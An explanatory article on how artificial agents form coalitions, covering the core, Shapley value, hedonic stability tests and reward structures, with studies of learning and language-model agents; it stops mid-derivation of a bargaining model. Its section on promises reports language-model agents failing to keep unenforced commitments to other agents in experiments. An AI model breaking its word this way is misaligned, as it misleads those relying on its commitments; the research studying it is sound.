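# How artificial agents compete for allegiance, and how rewards shape their coalitions

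## What does it mean for an artificial agent to take a side?

Artificial agents take sides when each has its own goal and they could team up in more than one way. They choose partners, agree on how to share what they earn, and sometimes leave for a better offer. Most of the vocabulary for this comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, note that coalitions, side payments and binding agreements take up half of the 1944 book by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern that brought the theory to economists.

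Most of the difficulties appear in a small case with three agents, A, B and C, and a job worth 100 points. Any two of them can finish the job, as can all three together, but an agent working alone earns nothing. Each agent therefore has to decide simultaneously whom to work with and what share of the points to accept. If A and B agree on 50 each, C gets nothing, so C would gain from almost any deal that replaces theirs. C can offer B 60 points and keep 40, which leaves B 10 points better off and A with nothing. A then has a reason to make an offer of its own. The bidding has no natural end, because every split of the 100 points leaves some pair who could do better together.

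*Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bachrach, Everett and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a parliament with 100 seats. Two parties hold 49 seats each, a third holds 2, and a government needs at least 50. Any two parties can govern together, so the party with 2 seats is as useful a partner as either of the large ones. An agent's bargaining strength here depends on how many winning partnerships it can complete, and its size or skill matters only if it changes that number.

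People who play this game for money do roughly what we would expect from the arithmetic. Tremewan and Vanberg (2015), in *The dynamics of coalition formation*, had 72 people bargain in groups of three over 12 points a second, which the group received only while at least two members agreed on a division. Among experienced players, an even split between two of them had about a 50% chance of lasting another second. When it broke, the next deal was between the outsider and one of the two insiders 58% of the time. In about half of those cases, the insider who switched got the larger share, so it looks very much as if the outsider offered more to get in.

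### The basic terms

An agent is a program that observes a situation and chooses actions towards a goal. A learning agent acquires its behaviour through reinforcement learning, a process of trial and error in which, over many games, it comes to favour the moves that earned it more numerical reward. In a language-model agent, a large language model chooses the actions, usually based on a goal that someone has written into its instructions. Habits from the model's earlier training also influence these choices and can conflict with that goal. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) points to a tension between a language model's disposition to be a helpful assistant and the demands of playing to win, and links it to the models' sensitivity to prompts and to other agents' behaviour.

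A coalition is a set of agents that act together. Its coalition value, written v(S) for a coalition S, is what it can earn by its own efforts. For the three-agent job:

- v(A) = v(B) = v(C) = 0
- v(A,B) = v(A,C) = v(B,C) = 100
- v(A,B,C) = 100

Writing the game this way assumes that a coalition's value depends only on its own members, not on how the outsiders organise themselves. *Coalitional Game Theory for Communication Networks* (2009) calls this the characteristic form. The assumption is reasonable for a job that two agents can finish undisturbed. If C could sabotage the work, or win a rival contract that made the job worth less, v(A,B) would depend on what C did, and a single number per coalition would no longer be enough.

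The reward structure is the rule that turns results into each agent's score or payment. A coalition's value is the total the group can earn, and the reward structure determines how much of that total each agent gets. In the three-agent job, the agents negotiate their shares themselves. An operator could instead impose equal shares or pay by effort, and the same agents with the same abilities might then choose different partners.

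### Allegiance and loyalty

An agent's allegiance is the coalition it is acting for at a given moment. Its loyalty is its tendency to keep that allegiance even when leaving would earn it more. Suppose agent B receives 50 points in a coalition with A, and C offers it 60. B's allegiance changes if it joins C, while staying with A is evidence of loyalty. Before C's offer, a loyal B and a disloyal B behave identically. Both terms describe choices an observer can record, without implying that a program feels attached to anyone.

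A test of loyalty therefore needs a tempting offer to switch sides. Tremewan and Vanberg examined whether players were more likely to refuse offers better than their current deal when their partner had also passed up such offers. In the first ten rounds, each better offer the partner had passed up lowered the chance of acceptance by about 6 percentage points, after allowing for differences between individuals. The effect nearly disappeared in later rounds. Those players were human. An artificial agent may stay with its partner only because it failed to work out that the rival offer was better, and an observer who sees only its choice can't distinguish that mistake from loyalty.

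Researchers can reduce the problem by making the comparison explicit. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) prompts a language-model agent to say whether it would leave its coalition for another. The prompt has the agent consider each group's skills, expected performance and coordination costs, then state a preference based on expected value per member. This makes the answers more consistent, but it also instructs the agent to decide on payoff, so an answer of "stay" shows its allegiance and very little about its loyalty.

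### Three ways to recruit

Take the position in which A and B have agreed on 50 each and C is trying to win B over.

C can use persuasion, which changes what B believes. Suppose C sends B a record in which A completes only four jobs in five. The deal with A still promises 50 points, but B now expects 40 from it on average, so an even split with a more dependable C looks better. C has done this without transferring any points or changing the rules. The record may be false, and B may be unable to check it.

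Beliefs about a partner can affect both choices in the three-agent job. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) reports evidence of this from 2,234 people, who played a similar game in which at least two of three players had to agree on how to split 12 points. Players saw each opponent labelled "Human" or "AI", but a person made every decision. In groups with both labels, players labelled "AI" took part in 83.5% of final agreements, against 88.2% for those labelled "Human", and earned about 18% less per round. Most of the earnings gap came from smaller shares in the deals they joined. The design cannot separate what people expected an AI to do from how much they thought it deserved, so beliefs about how an AI would act may explain only part of the penalty.

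With language-model agents, a message may have an effect even when it contains nothing new. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had one model, Qwen3-Next-80B, play three representatives, each told to maximize its own group's payoff. One representative chose one of four plans as the only offer, which passed only if all three voted for it. The proposer could always see every group's payoffs. When Ali also showed it how many groups would gain under each plan, which it could have counted for itself, deals that benefited everyone rose from 6 in 60 games to 31. Even the higher rate only roughly matched chance, since two of the four plans benefited everyone and a proposer picking at random would have offered one of them about half the time.

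C's second option is a side payment, a transfer that one agent promises another in return for its support. C offers B an even split plus 10 points from its own half, so B ends with 60. This changes what B receives but need not change B's opinion of A. In a job like this one, a side payment is equivalent to a more generous split because points can pass freely between agents. Game theorists call this property transferable utility, and *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) warns that it is easy to overlook because a model that assumes it leaves out whether the transfers are feasible and how large they are. Two programs with separate owners and no shared account may have no way to pay each other.

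The remaining method is to change the scoring rule, which changes what counts as success for every agent. Suppose the operator announces that a job finished by two agents now earns 60 points in total, while a job finished by all three still earns 100. If all three split the points evenly, any two of them together get about 67, more than the 60 they would earn without the third. C is therefore included without having persuaded the others or offered them anything. Usually only a designer or operator can change the rule, though a rival that could influence the scoring could do so too.

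Voting rules can have a similar effect, since they determine which sets of agents can win. In an earlier study that Ali reports, GPT-4.1 played bargaining games under two of these rules. With majority voting, 15 of 24 offers passed, each at some group's expense. When all three parties had to agree, only two offers passed, and both left everyone better off. Requiring unanimity protected the third party, but most negotiations ended without a deal.

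### Promises that bind and promises that do not

C's offer of 60 points is also a promise about the future. Suppose C collects the 100 points when the job is done and then owes B its share. If the agreement is binding, meaning that something outside the agents enforces it, such as a court, an escrow account or the software that runs the game, B gets its 60. If nothing enforces it, C does best by keeping all 100. B can foresee this, so it has no reason to leave A for C's promise.

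Game theory has two branches, which differ in whether players can make binding agreements. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, described a cooperative game as one in which players may communicate and form coalitions "which will be enforced by an umpire". His own theory assumed that each participant acts independently. In the 1994 Nobel seminar, John Harsanyi, who shared the prize with Nash, said that players can make enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats in a cooperative game but not in a non-cooperative one.

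The names mislead many newcomers, because agents in a cooperative game may be entirely selfish and fight over every point. Cooperative theory assumes that agreements will be enforced, so analysts can start from the coalition values and work out which coalitions will form and how they will divide the proceeds. Non-cooperative theory doesn't make this assumption. Analysts have to list each agent's possible moves, including breaking its word, and find combinations in which no agent gains by changing its own move alone. Nash also proposed connecting the two theories by modeling the negotiation itself, with its offers and replies, as moves in a larger non-cooperative game.

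Enforcement mostly changes when the competition for B takes place, but does not remove it. If the first signed agreement is final, C has to bid before A and B sign. If no agreement is final, C can keep bidding until the points are distributed, and B can defect (leave a coalition or break a promise to it for its own gain).

Cheap talk consists of messages that bind nobody and do not directly affect anyone's payoff. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) cites the standard result that such talk can carry information when the parties' interests are close enough. A and B both lose if each waits for the other to start the job, so "I will begin" is believable. "I will accept nothing under 70" is much less believable, because the sender gains from saying it whether or not it is true.

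Language models differ greatly in how reliably they keep unenforced promises when acting as agents. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents in a game where they crossed a board of coloured squares. Each step used up a chip of the matching colour, and almost all of each player's chips were one colour. The agents could promise to cover each other's later steps. Across six models, an average of 32% of promised payments failed to arrive when due, ranging from 1% for Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. Some of those failures came from agents that had run out of chips, so the figure overstates how often agents broke promises they could have kept. When the agents could first sign a contract whose payments the game made automatically, their joint score rose from 0.77 to 0.89 of the maximum. Another version of the contract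 let one player agree to give the other up to 20 of its points on reaching its goal, which is an enforced side payment.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a higher figure in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*. Nine models played one-off games in simulated groups of three to five, and departed from a publicly announced action in 56.6% of scenarios. But the experimenters had assigned the announcements, so the models had not chosen the promises they broke. Shi and colleagues expect models to break their own promises too, which is plausible but untested in their study. Even so, it would be unwise to treat a language-model agent's promise as binding unless something enforces it.

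### Where the evidence comes from

Theorems give the firmest results, within their assumptions. Nash proved that every finite non-cooperative game has at least one equilibrium point, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Experiments can't overturn such a proof, but they can show that its assumptions fit a given set of agents badly. *Does the grand coalition form?* acknowledges that much of its argument that an all-inclusive coalition will eventually form no longer holds if points aren't freely transferable.

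Simulations with simple rules help where the algebra becomes unmanageable. Nash (2008), in *The Agencies Method for Modeling Coalitions and Cooperation in Games*, modelled cooperation through acts of acceptance, in which one player lets another act for it. Nash, Nagel and colleagues (2012), in *The agencies method for coalition formation in experimental games*, described the players in that earlier work as robots and used the same procedure with human players in three-person games. Simulated players do only what their rules permit, so the results depend heavily on the choices of whoever wrote them.

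Bachrach and colleagues trained agents without instructing them how to negotiate. The agents found their own strategies, beat hand-written bots, and divided rewards much as cooperative game theory predicts. Their deals were binding, however, so the experiment has little bearing on whether such agents would keep a promise they could break.

Experiments with language-model agents are the natural choice for studying persuasion because they are quick to run and the agents can argue in ordinary words. They are also the hardest to generalise from. Ali's result depended on one added line of text, Wyse and colleagues only paired a model with a copy of itself, and newer models have already surpassed the ones in these studies.

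Observations outside the laboratory are few and messy. The best known concerns Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened on January 28, 2026. According to *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), more than 150,000 agents registered within 72 hours and sorted themselves into communities by topic. A security breach then exposed design flaws that cast doubt on every claim that the agents had acted on their own, so people may have steered much of what looked like the agents' own choice.

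## When does no agent want to change sides?

Every deal in the three-agent job leaves room for a better offer. A short calculation shows why, using the core, the set of divisions of a total reward that no group of agents could beat by leaving together.

Write x_A, x_B and x_C for the three payments. A division in the core pays out exactly what all the agents earn together, and it gives every coalition S at least its value v(S). Since any two agents can earn 100 points, the pairs impose these conditions:

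- x_A + x_B ≥ 100
- x_B + x_C ≥ 100
- x_A + x_C ≥ 100

Adding the three lines counts each agent's share twice, so twice the total must be at least 300, and the total must be at least 150. The job is worth only 100, so no division meets all the conditions and the core is empty. It would stay empty unless an outsider added 50 points.

The counter-offers can even lead back to where they started:

| Event | A gets | B gets | C gets |
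|---|---|---|---|
| A and B agree on an even split | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| C offers B 60 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| A offers C 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| B offers A 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Both agents in each new deal gain from it, and after three deals everyone is back where they started. No other split prevents this. At least one agent always gets more than nothing, so the other two hold less than 100 between them and could get 100 by leaving. This is true even of an equal three-way split, where any pair holds about 67.

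Agents may stop bidding even when the core is empty, because the core's definition considers only what agents can gain from the next deal. By that definition, B gains by leaving 50 points for 60, even though B has nothing one deal later. An agent that foresaw this might well turn down the 60.

The core depends on how much a pair can earn without the third agent. Dán (2025), in *Computational Game Theory*, analyzes the same game with the pair's earnings as a variable. The core is empty if a pair can earn more than two-thirds of what all three earn together. At exactly two-thirds, it contains only the equal division, and below that it contains a range of divisions. The earlier rule change, which cut the reward for a two-agent job to 60 points, therefore puts an even three-way split in the core.

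In *The Core*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham consider games in which every coalition earns either everything or nothing. An agent has a veto if no coalition can win without it, and the core of such a game is non-empty exactly when at least one agent has a veto. Suppose that only A knows the password to the system on which the job runs. B and C can no longer earn anything as a pair, and the only division in the core gives A all 100 points. This division is stable even though B and C get nothing, because if either demanded a share, A could work with the other, who would accept less.

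### Choosing partners when the shares are fixed

So far the agents could move points freely among themselves. Suppose instead that an operator has fixed each agent's share in every possible team. C can no longer offer B a better split, so B only decides whom to work with. *Hedonic coalition formation games* (Karakaya, 2011) describes hedonic games as coalition games in which the agents know in advance how each coalition will divide its payoff. Each agent then cares only about who is in its own coalition.

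The idea goes back to *Hedonic Coalitions* (Greenberg and Dreze, 1980), in which agents cared about both what they consumed and which group they belonged to. Later models were simpler because they kept only the preference about groups. But as *Hedonic games* (Aziz and Savani, 2016) acknowledges, hedonic preferences ignore how the agents in other coalitions group themselves. The model therefore suits rival teams much less well than teams that work side by side, since a strong rival makes an agent's own team worth less.

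Fixing the shares doesn't remove the cycle. In Aziz and Savani's running example, relabelled here, every agent likes being in a pair best, being alone second and being in a group of three least. A prefers B to C as a partner, B prefers C to A, and C prefers A to B. If A and B start as a pair, B would rather have C, and C would rather have any partner than none, so B and C pair up. C would then rather have A, who is alone and willing, so C and A pair up. A would then rather have B, who is now alone, so the first pair forms again.

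### Tests of stability and the freedom to leave

Whether a grouping is stable depends on whose consent an agent needs to move. Under Nash stability an agent needs nobody's consent, and a grouping is stable if no single agent would gain by moving to another coalition or going alone. Under individual stability, an agent may move only if the coalition it joins consents, and under contractual Nash stability, only if the coalition it leaves consents. Contractual individual stability requires the consent of both. *Nash Welfare in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* (2026) defines a coalition's consent to mean that the move leaves none of its members worse off.

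Karakaya treats these tests as rights of exit and entry, and gives an everyday case of each.

| Test | Whose consent a mover needs | Karakaya's example |
|---|---|---|
| Nash stability | Nobody's | An EU citizen moving to another EU country |
| Individual stability | The coalition it joins | A researcher changing teams |
| Contractual Nash stability | The coalition it leaves | A volunteer in an army |
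| Contractual individual stability | Both coalitions | A member of a criminal organisation |

A grouping is core-stable if no set of agents would all gain by leaving to form a new coalition together. Agents don't need the consent of their current partners to leave.

The more moves the rules allow, the harder it is for a grouping to be stable. Nash stability therefore implies both individual stability and contractual Nash stability, and each of those implies contractual individual stability. None of the reverse implications holds.

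Core stability and Nash stability do not imply each other. If three agents would like to work as a trio but dislike working in pairs, and all start alone, none gains by joining one other agent, so the grouping is Nash-stable. It isn't core-stable, because all three would gain by moving together. If instead A and B are happy as a pair and want nothing to do with C, who wants to join them, no group wants to break away, so the grouping is core-stable. It isn't Nash-stable, because the Nash test allows C to join without their consent. A stricter version of the core, in which a group can break away if at least one member gains and none loses, does imply individual stability.

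The cycle of preferences from Aziz and Savani shows that stability depends on the rules for leaving. When A and B are together and C is alone, B wants to join C, and C would welcome it, so the grouping fails the Nash, individual and core tests. But the same grouping is contractually Nash-stable, because B needs A's consent to leave and A, who would end up alone, withholds it. B still wants to leave. This can mislead an observer trying to measure loyalty, since an agent that needs its partners' permission to leave may stay for years without wanting to.

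Limits on coalition size can also keep an agent in a coalition it would rather leave. *Single-Deviation Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games with Constrained Coalition Sizes* (2025) considers only moves that keep every coalition within the permitted sizes. If the minimum size is two, a Nash-stable grouping can contain an agent that would be better off alone, because coalitions of one are not allowed.

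A grouping can pass both the Nash test and the core test even though two players would gain by swapping places. Karakaya gives a game with four players in which the only two groupings that pass both tests are {1,2} with {3,4}, and {1,3} with {2,4}. Players 2 and 3 both gain by swapping places in the first grouping, which produces the second. Players 1 and 4 then both gain by swapping places, which restores the first.

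Some kinds of preference guarantee a stable grouping. In an additively separable game, each agent assigns every other agent a number, its regard for that agent, and values a coalition at the sum of its regards for the other members. The game is symmetric if any two agents have equal regard for each other. Bogomolnaia and Jackson (2002), in *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures*, proved that every symmetric game of this kind has a Nash-stable grouping, using what *Nash Welfare in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* calls a potential function argument. Suppose an agent moves and gains 5. By symmetry, its old and new partners together also gain a net 5, so the total over all agents rises by 10. Every move that benefits the mover raises the total, so no grouping can recur. Since there are only finitely many groupings, the moves must eventually stop at one where no agent gains by moving.

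However, symmetry doesn't ensure that a core-stable grouping exists, and Karakaya cites a symmetric game that has none. A preference for similar partners can also guarantee some kinds of stability. In *Metric Hedonic Games on the Line* (2026), each agent has a position on a line and prefers to be close to its partners. Stable groupings always exist in the variants studied, both when agents move one at a time and when pairs swap, but some are much better for the agents than others.

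### Run-and-chase

The smallest game without a Nash-stable grouping has two agents. Alice wants to be alone, and Bob wants to be with Alice. If they are together, Alice gains by leaving, and if they are apart, Bob gains by joining her. No other grouping is possible, so the game has no Nash-stable grouping. If both agents keep acting on their preferences, Alice will keep leaving and Bob will keep rejoining her forever.

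Requiring either kind of consent stops the chase, and the kind required determines who gets their way. If Bob needs Alice's consent to join her, they stay apart, as she wants. If Alice needs Bob's consent to leave, they stay together, as he wants.

In *Causes of Stability in Dynamic Coalition Formation*, Boehmer, Bullinger and Kerkmann (2022) looked for a way to end the chase that leaves both agents free to move. They thought an endless chase was unreasonable in practice. After enough rounds, Bob might get frustrated and give up, or Alice might come to appreciate his effort and let him stay. In either case, the history of the chase changes what the agents want.

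### Resentment and appreciation

Their model keeps a number u_i(j) for agent i's regard for agent j, and updates it after every move. Suppose agent k has just moved:

- With resentment, every agent i that k left behind changes u_i(k) to u_i(k) − 1.
- With appreciation, every agent i that k joined changes u_i(k) to u_i(k) + 1.

All other regards stay the same, including k's regard for everybody else. The step of 1 is arbitrary, and the proofs work for any fixed step. They don't cover steps that vary from round to round, which can let a chase go on forever.

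Bob starts with a regard of 3 for Alice, Alice starts with a regard of −2 for Bob, and being alone counts as 0. With resentment, Bob's regard for Alice falls by 1 each time she leaves. After she has left three times, it is 0, so he gains nothing by joining her again and they remain apart. With appreciation, Alice's regard for Bob rises by 1 each time he joins her. It reaches 0 the second time, so she no longer gains anything by leaving and they remain together.

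The argument for larger groups is similar. An endless sequence of moves among finitely many agents has to repeat some moves infinitely often. If one of these repeated moves is an agent leaving a resentful partner, the partner's regard for that agent falls without limit. Eventually the partner refuses to take the agent back or stops pursuing it, so the move can't recur. Falling regard also changes how agents compare all their other options, which the proofs have to account for.

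Boehmer and colleagues checked this for agents that value a coalition by the sum of their regards for their partners, and for agents that use the average. They also considered a restriction that agents never join a coalition they like less than being alone. In the table, "ends" means that every sequence of moves stops at a stable grouping, "can cycle" means that they found an endless sequence, and "open" means that they could not determine which is true.

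| Memory and valuation | Core | Individual | Contractual Nash | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resentment, sum | Ends | Ends | Open | Open |
| Resentment, average | Open | Open | Open | Can cycle |
| Resentment, either valuation, with the restriction | Ends | Ends | Ends | Ends |
| Appreciation, sum | Can cycle | Open | Ends | Open |
| Appreciation, average | Can cycle | Open | Open | Can cycle |

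Resentment is the more dependable of the two. The failure with averages involves six agents and a loop of 18 moves, in which each agent leaves every other agent exactly once. By the end of a loop, all regards have fallen by 1, so the average over any set of partners has too, and the agents rank their possible partners as before. After enough loops they would all be better off alone, but no agent goes off alone during the loop. The restriction rules out such a loop.

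Appreciation fails to guarantee a stable grouping for a more familiar reason, which is that preferences can be circular. Suppose three agents have circular preferences like those in Aziz and Savani's example, and each has a regard of 4 for the next agent in the circle and 1 for the other. Pairs can form and break up in turn, with every agent joining both of the others equally often. Its regard for both then rises together, so its favourite doesn't change and the cycle can continue. Other sequences of moves in the same game do reach a stable grouping, but nothing makes the agents follow one of them.

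The outcome also depends on which agent remembers. Boehmer and colleagues tried a version in which an agent likes its partners less after leaving them. In run-and-chase, Alice then likes Bob less each time she leaves him, but Bob still wants to join her just as much, so the chase never ends.

Their simulations suggest that memory also helps games settle well beyond the cases they could prove, though settling can take many steps. They drew 100 random games with 50 agents, valued coalitions by the sum of regards, and set each regard to a random whole number between −100 and 100. The agents began alone, and at each step the program carried out one randomly chosen move that benefited the agent making it. None of the games settled within 100,000 steps without memory, but all of them did with either kind of memory, taking about 60,000 steps on average with resentment and 4,300 with appreciation.

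The groupings they settled into were poor. In every game, the resentful agents left one another so often that no positive regard remained, and they all ended up alone. Judged by their original regards, all 50 would have wanted to move. Appreciative agents typically formed one coalition of 40 or more, in which members on average liked only 59% of their companions, and about 22 of the 50 would have wanted to move by the same measure. Agents with both kinds of memory did better, forming about five coalitions, and only about 10 agents would have wanted to move. The memory therefore ended the cycling largely by changing what the agents wanted, rather than by finding groupings that suited their original preferences.

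The results are much better when agents broadly agree on who makes a good partner. In another set of games, Boehmer and colleagues gave each agent a base quality and drew every other agent's regard for it from values close to that number. Games with memory then settled in about 700 to 1,200 steps on average, and only about 5 of the 50 agents would have wanted to move if judged by their original regard for one another. Without memory, just 3 of 100 games settled, even with this broad agreement. Agents can also reach stability through something closer to loyalty, by counting their partners' payoffs as partly their own.

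### How hard it is to find a stable grouping

Checking a proposed grouping for Nash stability is easy. With 50 agents, there are at most 50 × 50 moves to check, one for each agent and each place it could go. Core stability is much harder to check because any set of agents might break away, and 50 agents form more than a thousand trillion sets. Boehmer and colleagues left the core out of their simulations for this reason.

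Finding out where the moves will lead is harder still. *Deviation Dynamics in Cardinal Hedonic Games* (Zech and Bullinger, 2025) examines whether the moves can end at a stable grouping, and whether they must, given the agents' regard for one another and a starting grouping. It uses a general form of consent in which a mover needs a certain share of the votes in the coalition it leaves and in the one it joins, counting only members who are not indifferent.

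If the coalition an agent leaves and the one it joins must both agree unanimously, the moves always end. Each move makes the mover better off and nobody worse off, so the agents' total value rises and no grouping can recur. If either requirement is lowered, even from 100% to 99%, the moves are no longer guaranteed to end. Deciding whether they can end is then NP-hard, and deciding whether they must end is coNP-hard. No known method answers either question for every game without the amount of computation growing extremely fast as the number of agents increases. This holds whether agents value a coalition by the sum of their regards or by an average.

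Zech and Bullinger prove it by building a known hard puzzle into a game. The puzzle has a set of objects and a list of triples of those objects, and the solver must choose triples that cover every object exactly once. Some agents in the game represent objects, others represent triples, and their possible moves correspond to choosing triples. One further agent can move only once the others have solved the puzzle. It can then join a separate group of agents that would otherwise cycle forever, which ends their cycle. A quick way to tell whether the moves can end would therefore also be a quick way to tell whether the puzzle has a solution. For the other question, the further agent starts a cycle instead of ending one.

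Suppose 50 agents start alone, value coalitions by the sum, and move only with everyone's consent until they have formed 10 coalitions. Zech and Bullinger show that 40 moves are enough, because one agent in each coalition can stay put while each of the others moves once. But they build this short route from a sequence of moves that has already led to the final grouping, using which agents never moved and the order in which the others made their last moves. That original sequence may be far longer. Agents that take whatever permitted move comes up are still guaranteed to reach a stable grouping, but they may need a number of moves that grows exponentially with the size of the game. The difficulty comes from one-sided regard, where one agent likes another that is indifferent to it. If only a few agents have such regards, a program can find a short route efficiently.

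These results all concern the worst case, and ordinary cases can be far easier. In the random games of Boehmer and colleagues, agents typically soon stopped moving when each move required the receiving coalition's consent, even without memory.

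## How does the way rewards are divided decide who joins whom?

The stability tests take the agents' preferences as given, but those preferences depend largely on the reward structure. Six common structures favour different coalitions:

| Reward structure | An extra member is welcome if | Coalitions it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | It adds more than the current share | Small groups, sorted by ability |
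| Payment by contribution | The others' pay doesn't fall | Large groups, if later arrivals still add value |
| One reward shared by all | It raises the overall total | Whichever grouping produces most |
| Fixed prize for a majority | The coalition needs its vote | Groups just large enough to win |
| Scoring by rank | It helps the others finish higher | Pacts that trade places in the ranking |
| Single winner | The others need it against a stronger rival | Temporary alliances |

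### Equal split

Equal shares end the bidding in the three-agent job because C can't offer B more than the 50 points B already gets with A. C would gain about 33 points by joining them, but A and B would each lose about 17.

The same thing can happen when a newcomer would do useful work. Suppose five agents could add 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 points to a project, and any group that forms loses 50 points to set-up.

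| Members, by what each adds | Total after set-up cost | Equal share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 100, 80 | 130 | 65 |
| 100, 80, 60 | 190 | 63 |
| 100, 80, 60, 40 | 230 | 58 |
| 100, 80, 60, 40, 20 | 250 | 50 |

The two most capable agents form a pair and admit no one else. A third member would add 60 points, but this would lower their shares because each already gets 65. The agents that add 60 and 40 points then form their own pair for 25 points each and turn away the last agent, which can't cover the set-up cost alone. The two pairs earn 180 points between them, while a single group of five would have earned 250.

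In *A Theory of Partnerships*, Levin and Tadelis (2002) show that an equal-sharing partnership stops admitting members when the next one's contribution equals the average share, building on an observation they credit to Benjamin Ward in 1958. A company keeps hiring until the next worker's contribution equals the going wage. A profitable partnership pays its members more than that wage, so it stops growing sooner. Levin and Tadelis think this selectiveness helps explain why lawyers and consultants form partnerships, because it reassures clients who can't judge quality in advance. However, the most able members may leave if they can earn more than an equal share elsewhere.

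Equal splitting makes groups easier to stabilise. In *Partnerships*, Farrell and Scotchmer (1988) proved that a core-stable grouping always exists under this rule, and that it is unique except in special cases. The group that offers the highest share stays together because none of its members can do better elsewhere. The same is then true of the best group the remaining agents can form, and so on until everyone is placed. Preferences can't run in a circle, as they did in Aziz and Savani's example, because all the members of a group value it equally. Farrell and Scotchmer also found that the rule keeps groups inefficiently small when agents differ in ability.

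### Payment by contribution

Paying agents for what they add sounds simple, but what an agent adds depends on who is already there. In the three-agent job, the second agent to arrive adds 100 points and the third adds nothing. The Shapley value deals with this by paying each agent its average added value over all the orders in which the agents could arrive:

φ_i = (1/n!) × Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

Here φ_i is agent i's payment, n is the number of agents, and n! is the number of possible orders. The sum covers every order, and P is the set of agents that arrive before i in a given order.

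In a voting game, only the party that completes a majority adds anything, so the calculation is a count of how often each party does so. The table gives the results for the parliament with 49, 49 and 2 seats, where 50 seats win, and for one with 50, 30 and 20 seats, where 51 win. The parties are labelled A, B and C in order of size.

| Order of arrival | Completes the majority: 49, 49, 2 | Completes the majority: 50, 30, 20 |
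|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | B | B |
| A, C, B | C | C |
| B, A, C | A | A |
| B, C, A | C | A |
| C, A, B | A | A |
| C, B, A | B | A |

In the first parliament, each party completes the majority in two orders out of six, so each gets one third. In the second, A completes it in four orders and B and C in one each, so their shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. B has 10 more seats than C but gets the same share, because C could complete every majority that B can.

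The case for calling the Shapley value fair rests on a proof that it is the only way of paying out the whole total that has three properties. Bachrach and colleagues explain that interchangeable agents get the same share and that an agent that never adds anything gets nothing. The 
payments for two games combined also equal the sum of the payments for each. The agents that Bachrach and colleagues trained agreed on splits close to the Shapley value.

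A fair division may not be stable. If the prize in the second parliament is 100 points, the Shapley division gives A about 67 and B and C about 17 each. A and B together get about 83 points, but they could win all 100 without C. A could offer B 25 points and keep 75, and both would gain, so the Shapley division is outside the core. B and C together have only 50 seats, which gives A a veto, so the only division in the core gives A everything.

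On the five-agent project, by contrast, no group gains by leaving if rewards are divided by the Shapley value. The first agent to arrive bears the set-up cost of 50, and each agent arrives first in a fifth of the orders. Each agent's payment is therefore what it contributes before that cost, minus 10 points, which gives 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. A smaller group would have to spread the same cost over fewer members. The Shapley division is in the core whenever an agent adds at least as much by arriving late as by arriving early, as is true on this project. A parliament doesn't meet that condition, because a party that arrives after the majority is complete adds nothing.

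An operator could also measure contribution by what each agent brings, whether or not the coalition needs it. *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol* describes evidence that parties in coalition governments share out ministries roughly in proportion to the votes they contribute, a pattern known as Gamson's Law. Under this rule, a party with 49 seats in the first parliament would get half the prize by joining the other large party, but 96% by joining the party with 2 seats. Both large parties would therefore want the small one as a partner, but it would get only 4% from either, even though its bargaining position is as good as theirs.

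### One reward shared by all

An operator can instead reward every agent based on the total that all of them produce. C can then no longer tempt B with a bigger share of the reward for the three-agent job, because B's reward depends only on that total. C could still try to persuade B that the two of them would do the job better, but if the agents agree about who works well together, they have no reason to compete.

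Equal sharing can discourage effort. Suppose an agent can spend 3 points' worth of effort to add 10 points to a total that everyone shares equally. With three agents, it gets back about 3.3 points, so the effort is worthwhile. With four, it gets back 2.5, so it does better by leaving the work to others. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990) found in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts* that an employer who can observe only joint output can write more efficient incentive contracts for small teams than for large ones.

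An operator of artificial agents can issue any number of points, so it could credit every agent with the full total. An agent that made the effort would then always earn its full 10 points. But in a large group, a learning agent would have trouble telling whether its own action or another agent's had raised the score.

### A fixed prize for any majority

When a majority wins a prize of fixed size, every unnecessary member reduces the others' shares. Suppose three votes out of five win 100 points. If all five agents share the prize equally, each gets 20, but any three of them could exclude the other two and get about 33 each. For this reason, the political scientist William Riker claimed that only minimal winning coalitions form, meaning winning coalitions that would lose if any member left.

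Principia Cybernetica Web's *Size Principle* quotes Riker's conditions that one player's gain must be others' loss, that side payments are possible, and that the players are rational and perfectly informed. Critics thought even these conditions were too weak to support the principle. Frohlich, in *The Instability of Minimum Winning Coalitions*, identified fairly general circumstances in which larger coalitions can form, and Hardin, in *Hollow Victory*, concluded that the principle is valid only for a very restricted class of games.

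In Riker's more cautious version for real social situations, people build coalitions as large as they *believe* will ensure winning. A spare member can be worth including when partners are unreliable. Suppose each promised vote arrives only 80% of the time. A coalition of three, which needs every vote, wins about 51% of the time, while a coalition of four wins about 82%. Each member's expected share rises from about 17 points to 20, even though four members split the prize.

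*Bargaining in Legislatures* (Baron and Ferejohn, 1989) models the negotiation to work out what a proposer must offer for a vote, which the size principle doesn't determine. In the simplest version of the model, a randomly chosen agent proposes a division, and all the agents vote on it. If a majority accepts, the game ends. Otherwise, a proposer is again chosen at random.

With three agents, 100 points and no cost of delay, the result follows in a few steps:

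1. If an offer fails, all three agents are in the same position, so each expects a third of the prize, or 33⅓ points.
2. An agent will therefore accept 33⅓ points and refuse anything less.
3. The proposer needs one vote besides its own. It pays one partner 33⅓, keeps 66⅔, and gives the third agent nothing.

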